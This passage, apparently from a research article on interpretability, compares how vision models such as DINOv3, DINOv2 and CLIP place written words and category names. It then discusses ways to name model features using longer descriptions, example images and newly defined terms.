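| DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| CLIP-B | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 |
| Untrained vision transformer | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, given the words as text | 96.7 | 74.0 | 24.0 |

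With 60 countries, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 6 points. That is too large to rank DINOv3 above CLIP, but DINOv3 clearly differs from DINOv2. Model size alone doesn't explain that difference, because DINOv2-G has more than a billion parameters.

Related words sometimes look alike, so Gjølbye and colleagues had to rule out spelling as the cause of their results. They measured overlap as the number of distinct letters two words share, divided by the number of distinct letters in the two words combined. "Germany" and "berlin" share three of ten letters, an overlap of 0.3. For each kind of related pair, the average overlap was at most 0.0125 above that of random pairs of the same lengths. They also tested whether nouns lie near others of their category, such as animals or foods. For this test, they sorted the nouns into four groups by spelling, with each category equally represented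 in every group. The untrained network provides a further check because it responds only to visual form. It found a third of the words that differ by one letter but almost no capital cities.

In the large models, similarity between words still depends more on spelling than on meaning. For each of the 150 words, the team compared a synonym with a word that differs by one letter, such as "flashlight" and "touch" for "torch". In DINOv3-7B, the synonym was closer for only 17 words.

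The written words also lined up with pictures of what they name. In DINOv3-H, more than half of 200 category names were closer to the average picture of their own category than to that of any of the other 999. The alignment barely changed when the team left out pictures in which they detected text. The source of this structure is still unclear, but the team suggests that words acquire associations from the scenes around them or from other text in the same image. Most of DINOv3's training pictures came from Instagram, where a photograph may well have "Berlin, Germany" printed across it. Some captions may therefore have reached DINOv3 as text within the images, which weakens the contrast with CLIP.

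The DINOv3 study starts with existing words and checks where the model places them, so it doesn't show that the model's features are easy to describe. Testing that would mean starting with the model's own groupings and checking whether any words fit, because a model could place every word in a dictionary sensibly and still have thousands of features that lie far from all of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports a related result for supervised image classifiers trained without text. After a suitable rotation, a language model's vector for a word raised the classifier's score for the matching image category. But the paper tested only classifier directions that belonged to categories people had already named.

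The human scores also show no sign of a link. Colin and colleagues tested a DINOv3 model about the size of ViT-B. DINOv3-B, the model of that size in the table, found no capitals, so this kind of structure is unlikely to explain DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 in the pointing task.

The finding could still help researchers name features without CLIP. They could print candidate words on photographs and look for the word whose direction is closest to a feature's. For ImageNet categories in DINOv3-H, the right name was among the ten closest of 200 candidates in 68% of cases. But those categories were familiar objects with one-word names. The method would also pick a closest word for a feature that represents sloping ground, even if none of the candidates described it well.

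### Longer descriptions, example images or new terms

When people can learn a concept but no short phrase conveys it, the easiest remedy is a longer description. A few extra words are probably enough for most of the DINOv2 features above. But a longer description can turn into a list, which could fit even an incoherent cluster. Researchers can avoid this by testing each addition on new images. For example, if "wet street" scores 70% with hard negatives, "wet street at night" scores 88% and "wet street at night with parked cars" scores 88.5%, then "with parked cars" improves the score too little to include.

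Example images suit textures and styles that people recognise but struggle to explain. They take up far more room than written descriptions, since ten images for each of 32,000 features would make 320,000 images. People cannot use them in a sentence or search for them by typing, and two people may infer different concepts from the same set. A score based on both words and images no longer measures whether words alone can describe a concept, so researchers should report it separately.

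A pair of pictures that differ in only one property, such as the same street with and without shadows, can be as useful as ten examples. The pair has to show the right contrast, which may not be clear from the distances between the model's features. Fel and colleagues found pairs of DINOv2 features that point in almost opposite directions, such as a feature for white shirts and a feature for black shirts. Their cosine similarity is extremely low, so a program that picks the most similar feature for comparison would never pair white shirts with black ones, even though readers need that contrast most.

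A new term requires a definition once and then saves words at every use. Suppose a plain description takes $p$ words, the version with the new term takes $t$, and the definition takes $d$. For $n$ features, the term is shorter overall when

$$n(p - t) > d$$

The description "Active away from the rabbit, but only when a rabbit is present" has 12 words, and "rabbit, elsewhere" has two. If defining "elsewhere" takes 25 words, the term saves words overall once at least three features use it. A special word for the brim of a dome would probably never save words, because few features would use it.

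Readers also have to learn the term "elsewhere", so any test should count its definition as part of the description. A good way to check that people understand the term is to teach it with rabbit examples and then ask where "fox, elsewhere" is active in a new picture. People who can't answer have learned the term only as a label for the rabbit feature.
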